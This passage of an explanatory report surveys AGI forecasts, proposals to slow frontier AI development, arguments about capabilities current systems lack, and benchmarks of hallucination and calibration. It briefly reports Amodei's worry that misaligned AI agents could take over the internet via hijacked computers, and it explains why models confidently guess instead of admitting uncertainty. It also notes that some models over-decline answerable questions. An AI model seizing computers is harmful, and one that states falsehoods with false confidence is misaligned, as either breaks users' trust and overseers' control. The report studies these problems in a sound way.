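The threshold matters less than the doubling time. Raising the threshold fivefold, from 20x to 100x, adds only a year at the 5-month rate because it requires just over two more doublings, whereas a longer doubling time slows every doubling. The doubling time is also hard to measure. In the Anthropic surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newest model in the data was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

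The starting value is no more certain. Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between the 4x in Anthropic's April survey and the 1.04x to 1.2x found in a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR thought its figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. With everything else unchanged, the calculation gives September 2027 if it starts from 4x and May 2029 if it starts from 1.2x.

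Tadepalli has a good argument against the high survey figures. By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting uplift of 12x in informal polls. He calculates that even 7x would mean the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, and he doubts its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep its newest models, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, which he converts to a speed-up of about 1.3x. That figure probably understates AI's total help, because the alternative was falling back on GPT-5.2, not working without AI. Still, the gap between 1.3x and 12x suggests that estimates depend heavily on how the question is posed.

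The full model gives Kokotajlo a date earlier than May 2028. It lets the doubling time shorten as AI takes over more of the coding and lets automation speed up the research that produces better AI.

### The November revision

Three months later the forecast dates had moved much closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

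The main cause was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which the group took to imply that AI had progressed at 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, the model with Kokotajlo's inputs had estimated less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

The group then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, gave July or September 2027. A trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI had automated gave late 2027, while self-reported uplift gave mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from the full model, after the group discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate of the speed-up.

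February 2027 is the least trustworthy of these estimates. Few of the original model's futures matched, so the date depends on the model's more extreme settings, and the group had not worked out why the model had been wrong. The simpler methods avoid that problem, but several rely on figures from a single company, some of which are its own staff's opinions. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly because the matter was urgent and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusions.

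Mowshowitz thinks the revision is in the right direction but slightly too large. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Tadepalli's objection to the 35–65% figure is more serious. METR examined whether AI was speeding up AI research, so its findings can support an earlier forecast for automated research. They are not evidence about how long the step from there to automating law, medicine and management would take, and the group's model had always assumed that step would be quick.

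### From "AI 2027" to late 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) depicts an invented company that automates coding early in 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of that year. The year 2027 was the authors' most likely single year for AGI, but many readers took it as the date by which the authors thought AGI more likely than not. In *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives Kokotajlo's median at publication as 2028 and other team members' medians as between the later 2020s and the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, meaning that events would move more slowly about four times in five.

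The details of the AI 2027 scenario were less likely still. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that he and his co-authors chose what they thought most likely on the large questions and then had to fill in specifics. He recalls that they gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the goals the AIs end up with in the story.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for AGI moved later for most of a year and then moved earlier again. The table gives these medians from the records of the AI Futures Project. The April 2026 row applies the shift of about a year and a half that they announced that month.

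| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

A new forecasting model accounts for part of the move to later dates. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The revision of November 2026 came from evidence that AI was speeding up research more than the group had expected. The size of this speedup is uncertain, and changes in its estimate have moved the dates in both directions and could do so again.

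Judgement also played a part. In April 2026 Kokotajlo shortened the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle, from those that take a skilled person three years to those that take one, because Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The change may have been sensible, but it brought his date forward without any new measurement of the threshold. Kokotajlo's forecast with a median of 2030, which Ord reproduces, is now out of date.

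### What company leaders say

Amodei has given different timelines for different developments. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously, or between early 2027 and early 2028. In an interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, *We are near the end of the exponential*, he put "a country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AGI, a few years away. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. In his essay of 30 November, he wrote that AI cannot yet build its successors without human involvement but may be able to "in the near future".

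Anthropic has also made a more definite prediction, that AGI will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects this to be clearly proven wrong by mid-2027. But the post also expects AI to be speeding up research engineering at the leading companies by about 2x in early 2027, close to Kokotajlo's estimate for coding in August 2026.

Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April 2025 that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both predicted AGI within five years, or by about the spring of 2030. Altman now calls AGI very poorly defined, so it would be hard to say whether his prediction had failed. Company leaders gain when investors believe in early dates, but their predictions still have some value. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders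 had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months.

### If the companies slow down

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with nobody deliberately slowing it down. Before then, the group's supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. Its dates from before and after the change are therefore not strictly comparable.

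This condition became more important in the second half of 2026. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support the tools needed to "pace the frontier" (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called this "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

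A delay that is large in a race between companies can have little effect on when a capability arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so it can start the later training run with better methods.

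Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested this proposal using the AI Futures Project's model. The delay is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) favour a 15% cap on the computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable.

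| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks to a Superhuman AI Researcher; 4 weeks to white-collar automation; 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60–90-day wait | 2 months to a Superhuman AI Researcher; 3.5–5 months to white-collar automation |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 15% cap from January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI |

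Of these measures, only the cap comes near the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped slowing down might provide. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that this would help, but less than other proposals, partly because companies could game the measure.

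Suppose a forecaster gives white-collar automation a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, the middle of the group's range. A four-month delay of this kind would move their median from the end of December 2027 to the end of April 2028. Their probability of arrival before 2028 would drop to the probability they previously gave for arrival by the end of August 2027.

The condition also affects how to judge the forecast later. If governments imposed a strict cap in January and 2027 ended without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the forecasters could fairly say that their prediction had not been tested. The steps Anthropic has announced would not justify that claim, because by Lifland's own figures they would delay the milestone by only a few weeks.

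## The view that essential capabilities are still missing

Most researchers who deny that AGI has arrived can name something today's systems lack, but they disagree about how much of the current technology an AGI could use. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, expects large language models to be a key part of the first AGI and thinks they probably need one or two more breakthroughs. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner for his work on neural networks, thinks large language models are the wrong foundation for AGI.

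This difference affects timelines. Companies could add a missing part to systems they already sell, using their existing chips and staff. A new foundation would first have to work, and then catch up with language models that keep improving.

| Who | What they say is missing | Date of statement | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Continual learning, memory, consistent reasoning | April and October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |
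| Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI co-founder | Continual learning, computer use, handling of images and sound | October 2025 | About a decade |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | Learning on the job | June 2025 | Even chance by 2032 |
| Ilya Sutskever, former OpenAI chief scientist | Generalising as well as people do | November 2025 | 5 to 20 years |
| Yann LeCun | World models learned from sensory data | March 2024 | At least a decade |
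| Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed, Oak Lab | Learning from their own experience | September 2025 (Sutton) | None given |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Reliable reasoning | December 2024 | Not by the end of 2027 |

Most of these statements are older than GPT-6 Astra, and some of the speakers may have changed their minds since. The timelines also refer to different milestones. Patel's is for an AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does, while Marcus's is only his bet against Miles Brundage that AI will not manage eight of their ten tasks in time.

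### Present systems with a few additions

In a January 2026 interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, Hassabis said he wanted systems that keep learning, plan further ahead and use their context windows more efficiently by storing only what is important. He left open whether larger versions of existing methods would achieve this, but his best guess was that it would take one or two big new ideas.

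His best argument is that his laboratory has already built programs that learn continually, though only in games. AlphaZero learned from scratch by playing against itself, and he says related programs could also build on what they already knew. Researchers do not yet know whether such methods can work in the real world, where there are no fixed rules and often no clear score, or whether they can be combined with a language model.

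Hassabis has kept much the same list of obstacles while bringing his date forward. In January he put AGI five to ten years away, between 2031 and 2036. In April he still named continual learning, memory and uneven reasoning as obstacles, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). By May he expected AGI around 2030, possibly in 2029, and told Axios that he had grown more confident because AI agents had started to work (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in October he said two to three years.

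This change is harder to interpret because Hassabis admits, 24matins reports, that he has been using a more urgent tone so that governments and economists take the prospect seriously. His definition of AGI may also have become easier to meet. In January he included physical skills such as sport, but the definition he and his fellow directors of the DeepMind Institute published in September covers only cognition. Even so, he shows that someone can believe important capabilities are missing and still expect AGI within three years.

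A list of gaps implies a date only if it comes with an estimate of how long each gap will take to close. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) is the most explicit attempt at such an estimate. Adam Khoja co-wrote the ten-ability definition of AGI, and the essay covers the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points. It sorts the work required into three sizes: ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" like the first reasoning models of 2024, and a "paradigm shift" like the pretrained transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

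Khoja and Hiscott judged that ordinary engineering would probably be enough to close every gap except long-term memory storage, which needed a standard breakthrough. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% on their definition by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Sorting the gaps this way is useful because other people can dispute each judgment separately. The dates are less secure, because nobody can schedule a breakthrough and a single earlier example is little evidence of how often breakthroughs happen.

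Karpathy started from a similar list and reached a much later date. In October 2025 he told Patel that AI agents "just don't work". He said they couldn't use computers, and added, "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." He thought fixing these problems would take about a decade. When Patel asked why he expected ten years rather than one or fifty, Karpathy said it was his intuition from about fifteen years in the field. Fortune (2025) reports that he described his timeline as five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions, which suggests he was comparing it with predictions of one or two years.

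His evidence about how models fail is more specific than his date. He had just written nanochat, a compact program for training a chatbot, and its code was unlike most code on the internet. The coding models he tried kept misunderstanding it because they had "too much memory" (quoted in Willison, 2025) of the usual ways of doing things. A programmer new to the project would also have habits, but would normally drop them after a few corrections.

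Sutskever made a related point on Patel's podcast a month later. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and one who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student, only more so. He thinks this explains why they can do brilliantly on tests and then make the same mistake twice in ordinary work. He therefore expects progress to depend more on new research ideas than on building larger models.

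In a June 2025 essay, Patel argued that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, study their own failures and pick up small improvements as they go. He compares working without this ability to learning the saxophone when each pupil gets only one attempt. After each failure, the teacher writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next pupil, who has never held the instrument. Patel argues that nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

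The saxophone analogy is the best reply to Greg Brockman's view that it makes no difference whether memory is stored in the weights or in a scratchpad, because some skills can't be taught through writing alone. The analogy is less convincing for work that consists largely of written rules and facts, such as applying a company's expenses policy. An AI also begins with broad knowledge, unlike a pupil who has never seen a saxophone.

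### A different foundation

LeCun's case begins with how much information a child receives. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, the total is

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model in 2024, which would take a person more than a hundred thousand years to read. In LeCun's view, the child has learned how objects move, fall and break, while the model has learned how people write about these things. He concludes that human-level AI has to learn mainly from sensory data such as video.

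The byte count exaggerates the difference, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. LeCun replies that this repetition makes it possible to learn from vision. People blind from birth pose a harder problem for his argument, because they develop normal general intelligence from far less sensory data. But they still act on the world and feel the results, so their case is stronger evidence against the importance of sight than against the importance of experience.

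*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes LeCun's proposed alternative. The system would learn to predict an abstract summary of the next scene, leaving out details that nobody could foresee. When watching a car approach a junction, for example, it should predict that the car will turn or go straight, but not how every leaf on the trees behind it will move. It could then use this world model to imagine the results of several actions before choosing one.

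Hassabis agrees that AGI will need a world model, so the two men differ mostly about how to get one. He told Kantrowitz that Google's video generator Veo already has some intuitive grasp of how liquids and objects behave, since it can produce scenes that look right. One way to test for such a grasp is to show a model videos and ask whether the events in them are physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models of October 2025 did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, Meta's version of this test. They expected ordinary engineering to fix this, but their main reason was that general progress tends to improve everything.

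Sutton and Javed instead object that language models learn from people's words and then stop learning. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, and Javed is his former student. Their argument, summarised in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, rests on the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any system inside it. Whatever a system learns is therefore only an approximation. It will be wrong in places nobody can predict, and the system can correct it only by continuing to learn while it acts.

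An AI that handles purchasing for a factory would encounter things no training set could include, such as a supplier who in March starts delivering late or a manager who says "urgent" about everything. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" for a similar reason. They argue that a simulator is much simpler than the world, so practising in one can't replace experience.

Sutton still credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed also say that catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind their training algorithm. If they are right, other companies could presumably use those ideas to add continual learning to language models. The case for starting again would then depend on the rest of their programme, in which a system has goals and learns from the results of its actions.

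Hassabis conceded to an audience at Stanford that he had not expected a system to learn language so well from the internet without acting in the world (McDowell, 2026). He suspects that language carries more information about the world than linguists thought, and that human raters pass on a little of their own experience when they judge a model's answers. This result is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what text can't teach, but it doesn't show that text can teach everything else.

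Gary Marcus's doubts are older and concern whether neural networks learn general rules. In experiments in the 1990s, he trained small networks to copy a binary number from input to output, using only even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. When he gave a trained network an odd number, it tended to copy every digit except the final 1, which it changed to 0. Every training example had ended in 0, so the network had learned to produce a 0 there whatever the input. A person shown the same examples would probably guess that the rule was "copy the number".

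Marcus has long argued that networks do well near their training data and unreliably away from it, and that more data extends the range they handle well but doesn't remove the limit. He proposes combining networks with symbolic programs, which apply a rule the same way in every case. Developers now partly follow this advice when they give models calculators, programming tools and proof checkers. Hassabis is also interested in such hybrids, and cites AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search procedure. Marcus may therefore be right that reliable reasoning needs hybrids but overestimate how much this will delay AGI.

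Some of the critics have a commercial interest too: LeCun and Sutton have both founded companies to develop their alternatives.

### The AAAI survey

In a survey of 475 researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is the best-known figure for expert doubt.

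The survey shows that most of these researchers expected to need something new, but it didn't measure how long they thought that would take. People often cite it as evidence that AGI is far away, but some people who think new ideas are needed also think AGI could be close. Hassabis would have been among the 76% in January 2026, since he leaned towards needing new ideas, and he now expects AGI by 2029. Khoja also thought that a breakthrough was necessary and still gave even odds for 2028.

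The wording also leaves unclear what counted as "current approaches". The first reasoning models were about six months old when the survey came out, and some respondents may have considered the reinforcement learning behind them a new approach. The survey records opinion in early 2025, before most of the progress that has since changed forecasters' minds.

### When a gap delays AGI

Whether a missing ability pushes back the date depends on four questions.

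1. Does generality require it?
2. Is it really absent?
3. Can a scaffold supply it?
4. How fast is the gap closing?

Scientific creativity shows why the definition has to come first. Hassabis requires AGI to match the greatest human scientists and artists, because the human brain is capable of their work. He proposes what he calls the Einstein Test, in which a system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 has to work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. (A fair version would be difficult to run, since far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use, and a failure might only reflect the shortage.)

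Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. An inability to produce such exceptional work would delay only full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it.

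Models sometimes fail a test because they lack a different ability from the one it is meant to measure. Khoja and Hiscott describe a visual IQ test on which leading models did worse than most people. When the testers described the same puzzles in words, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. An engineer found that enlarging the puzzles in an early ARC test, without changing their logic, made models do much worse. Both results suggest that the models could reason well enough but had trouble seeing the puzzles. An employer still couldn't rely on them to read technical drawings, but a developer would try to improve their vision rather than their reasoning.

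Memory is the main example of a gap that a scaffold may fill. A model can use a long context window to make up for its lack of long-term memory, but Khoja and Hiscott call this a "capability contortion" and think it becomes impractical over weeks or months. Their objection doesn't apply to the many tasks that take less than a week. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas goes further, arguing that language models can call on other programs to make up for their weaknesses, so a model's own limits needn't limit the whole system.

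The rate of progress is easiest to estimate where a test already gives intermediate scores. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, a gain of about 1.8 points a month. At that pace, models would reach the human average of 88.9% in another ten months, around June 2026. This straight-line projection is crude, but even a crude one is impossible for long-term memory storage, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero, because we can't tell from those scores whether progress is close or far away.

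An ability has to pass all four of these tests before its absence delays AGI. Suppose a sceptic is 80% sure that AGI requires some ability, 80% sure that systems really lack it, 70% sure that no scaffold can supply it and 60% sure that the gap is closing slowly, with each figure assuming the ones before it. The chance that this gap causes a delay is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.27.

So a sceptic can be fairly confident at every step and still have a weak case about any one ability. A long list of missing abilities makes a stronger case. With five independent gaps of this kind, the chance that at least one causes a delay is 1 − 0.73⁵, or about 79%. But the items on real lists overlap. For example, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* points out that Hassabis sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" to mean continual learning. If the five gaps were really two,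 the chance would fall to about 47%. To show that AGI is far off, sceptics therefore need to show that their items are separate problems, or that one of them is very hard.

### Earlier lists and what became of them

People who expect AGI soon reply that AI has already gained capabilities that earlier lists said it lacked. In January 2022, LeCun gave the example that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He thought no text explained this obvious fact and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Within little more than a year, OpenAI's language models could answer questions like this correctly.

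One item on Karpathy's list became outdated even faster. In October 2025 he said that agents couldn't use computers, but eleven months later Brockman based his case for an AGI era on Astra's ability to use them. Astra's OSWorld score shows that the skill is still unreliable, but it is no longer absent. Karpathy's broader complaint that agents didn't work has also weakened. In the spring of 2026 Hassabis told his Stanford audience that agents were "genuinely useful in people's workflows", though still at an early stage.

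Continual learning has consistently appeared on lists of missing capabilities. Hassabis said in January 2026 that the technique "has not been cracked yet" and mentioned the problem again in April. Models now have larger context windows and keep better notes, but their weights still normally stay fixed after release.

This record should make anyone cautious about saying that AI will never do a particular task. It is weaker evidence that continual learning will soon follow, because the successes came on tasks that are easy to practise and score. A developer can write thousands of exercises in operating a computer, have a program check the results and train a model on them. Training a model to get better at a particular job over six months is much harder, since each attempt takes six months and the result is hard to score. Automated researchers might find a way round this, but they would face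 the same slow feedback.

In the essay that launched the DeepMind Institute in September, Hassabis and Legg of Google DeepMind and James Manyika of Google conceded that today's systems fail at some basic tasks, but wrote that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon", according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). Legg nevertheless told the Financial Times that it was too early to say AGI had arrived.

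## Can the systems tell when they are uninformed or wrong?

Hallucination, in which a model confidently states a plausible falsehood, is one of the gaps that companies expect to close soon. GPT-5 lost most of its marks for memory retrieval in the ten-ability test because it hallucinated. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to fix the problem, because Anthropic's Claude models already hallucinated far less than OpenAI's and came close to the rate at which people misremember.

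Telling when you are uninformed or wrong takes three abilities. Suppose someone asks a colleague when their firm moved offices. She may realise at once that she never knew. If she does answer, she may say how sure she is, with a confidence that matches how often she is right. And she may reread her answer later and notice that the date is before the firm existed. A person or a language model can be good at one of these and bad at the others.

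In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models answer questions, then showed them their answers and measured the probability they gave to each being true. With the right question format, larger models gave more accurate probabilities. The researchers also trained models to estimate, before answering, the chance that they knew the answer. These estimates were fairly reliable on familiar kinds of question, but less so on new ones.

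### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. To test a model's calibration, researchers group its answers by stated confidence and count how many in each group are right. Here is an invented example with 100 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
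|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 points |

The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 0 = 12 points.

This model is overconfident, but it gives higher confidence to the answers that are more often right. A user who kept records could learn to read its "95%" as 80%. A model that assigned 69% confidence to every answer would have a calibration error of zero, since 69 of the 100 answers are right, but its confidence figures wouldn't help a user decide which answers to check. Useful confidence figures have to distinguish good answers from bad ones as well as be right on average.

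Training can make a model overconfident on average but barely reduce its ability to tell good answers from bad. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared successive training stages of four small open models. Preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better-rated of two answers, raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about nine points, while accuracy barely changed. Most of the added overconfidence disappeared when Moon adjusted a single number that softens all of a model's probabilities together.

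Such corrections don't always carry over to new subjects. Moon fitted one on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and used it to decide which questions the models should answer in PopQA, which covers both popular and obscure subjects. With a heavy penalty for errors, the models scored worse than if they had answered nothing.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best-known explanation of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

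Pretraining is part of the explanation. A model that has never seen someone's birthday can give each of the 365 dates an equal chance, which is perfectly calibrated. But to complete the sentence "Kalai was born on", it has to pick one, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result. Under simplifying assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear in the text many times.

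Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because companies tune and choose models by their scores on tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, along with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

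p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. Take a model that is 60% sure of an answer when the threshold is 0.75. An error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so guessing earns on average

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6,

and it should decline. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.) Under ordinary marking an error costs nothing, so the same guess earns +0.6. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is better than silence.

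*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, published in Nature, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy. When the instructions explained the scoring, including when wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini.

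Experiments with training rewards support the argument too. In *KARL* (2026), models rewarded only for right answers stopped abstaining altogether. Rewarding abstention brought it back but usually lowered accuracy, and with some settings a model quickly learned to decline every question.

The argument is weaker as an excuse for the companies. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, and a company can penalise wrong answers in its own training however public leaderboards score them, though the leaderboards give it a reason not to.

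### Tests that penalise wrong answers

The most useful test of this kind for current models is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, November 2025). It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models can't search the web and are told that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1, and the threshold above which answering raises the expected score is a 50% chance of being right.

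When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience*, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question, scoring zero, would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro later led with 33, and Artificial Analysis then reported that GPT-6 Astra led with 44. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 in the current standings, which use *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. This version drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the gain does not come from an easier test.

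The table shows where it came from. Some of the figures follow by arithmetic from those the company publishes.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Wrong, as a share of questions it didn't get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 5 | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79% | 12% | 67 | 57% |

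Claude Fable 5.1 answered nearly twice as many of the questions correctly as Claude 4.1 Opus, mostly because it had more knowledge. But when Fable 5.1 didn't get a question right, it was more likely than the older model to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

The last column, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, is easy to misread. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated: it is 80% sure of every answer and right 80% of the time. With a penalty of 1, it should answer everything. All its failures would then be wrong answers, so its hallucination rate would be 100%. A model that declines every question has a rate of zero. In the current standings, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Neither a net score nor a hallucination rate therefore shows whether a model is well calibrated. Researchers would need the model's stated confidence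 in each answer to determine that.

The lowest hallucination rate, 4%, belongs to two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. Their net scores are no higher than 64, so they answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2. Which model is better depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost 9 points, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, which is worse than not answering at all. A model with 60% right answers and a 4% hallucination rate would score about 46. Nobody told the models to expect such a penalty, though, and Fable 5.2 might have answered differently if it had known.

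In their Nature study, Kalai and colleagues told models the penalty for a wrong answer. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. All four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9. These models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

Small open models hardly respond to the stakes. Moon tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have risen. The models were reacting to the phrase they were offered, with little regard to the probability of being right. Moon then trained one of them to take account of the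 threshold. It learned to decline 99% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, but when asked to keep its reply to a few words, it answered more than 90% of them.

Declining to answer too often is also a failure. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other subjects, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions.

### Questions that have no answer

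Some questions call for "I don't know" however much a model has learned. For example, nobody can say how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some leave out essential facts, some rest on a false premise, and others ask about things nobody knows. The researchers made unanswerable mathematics problems by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary ones.

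They tested 20 models from the period of GPT-4o and o1, and larger models were hardly better at declining than small ones. Training models to reason made things worse. Two reasoning models declined 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science, where they had practised most. Giving them more room to think generally lowered the figure further. (Another language model did the marking, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.)

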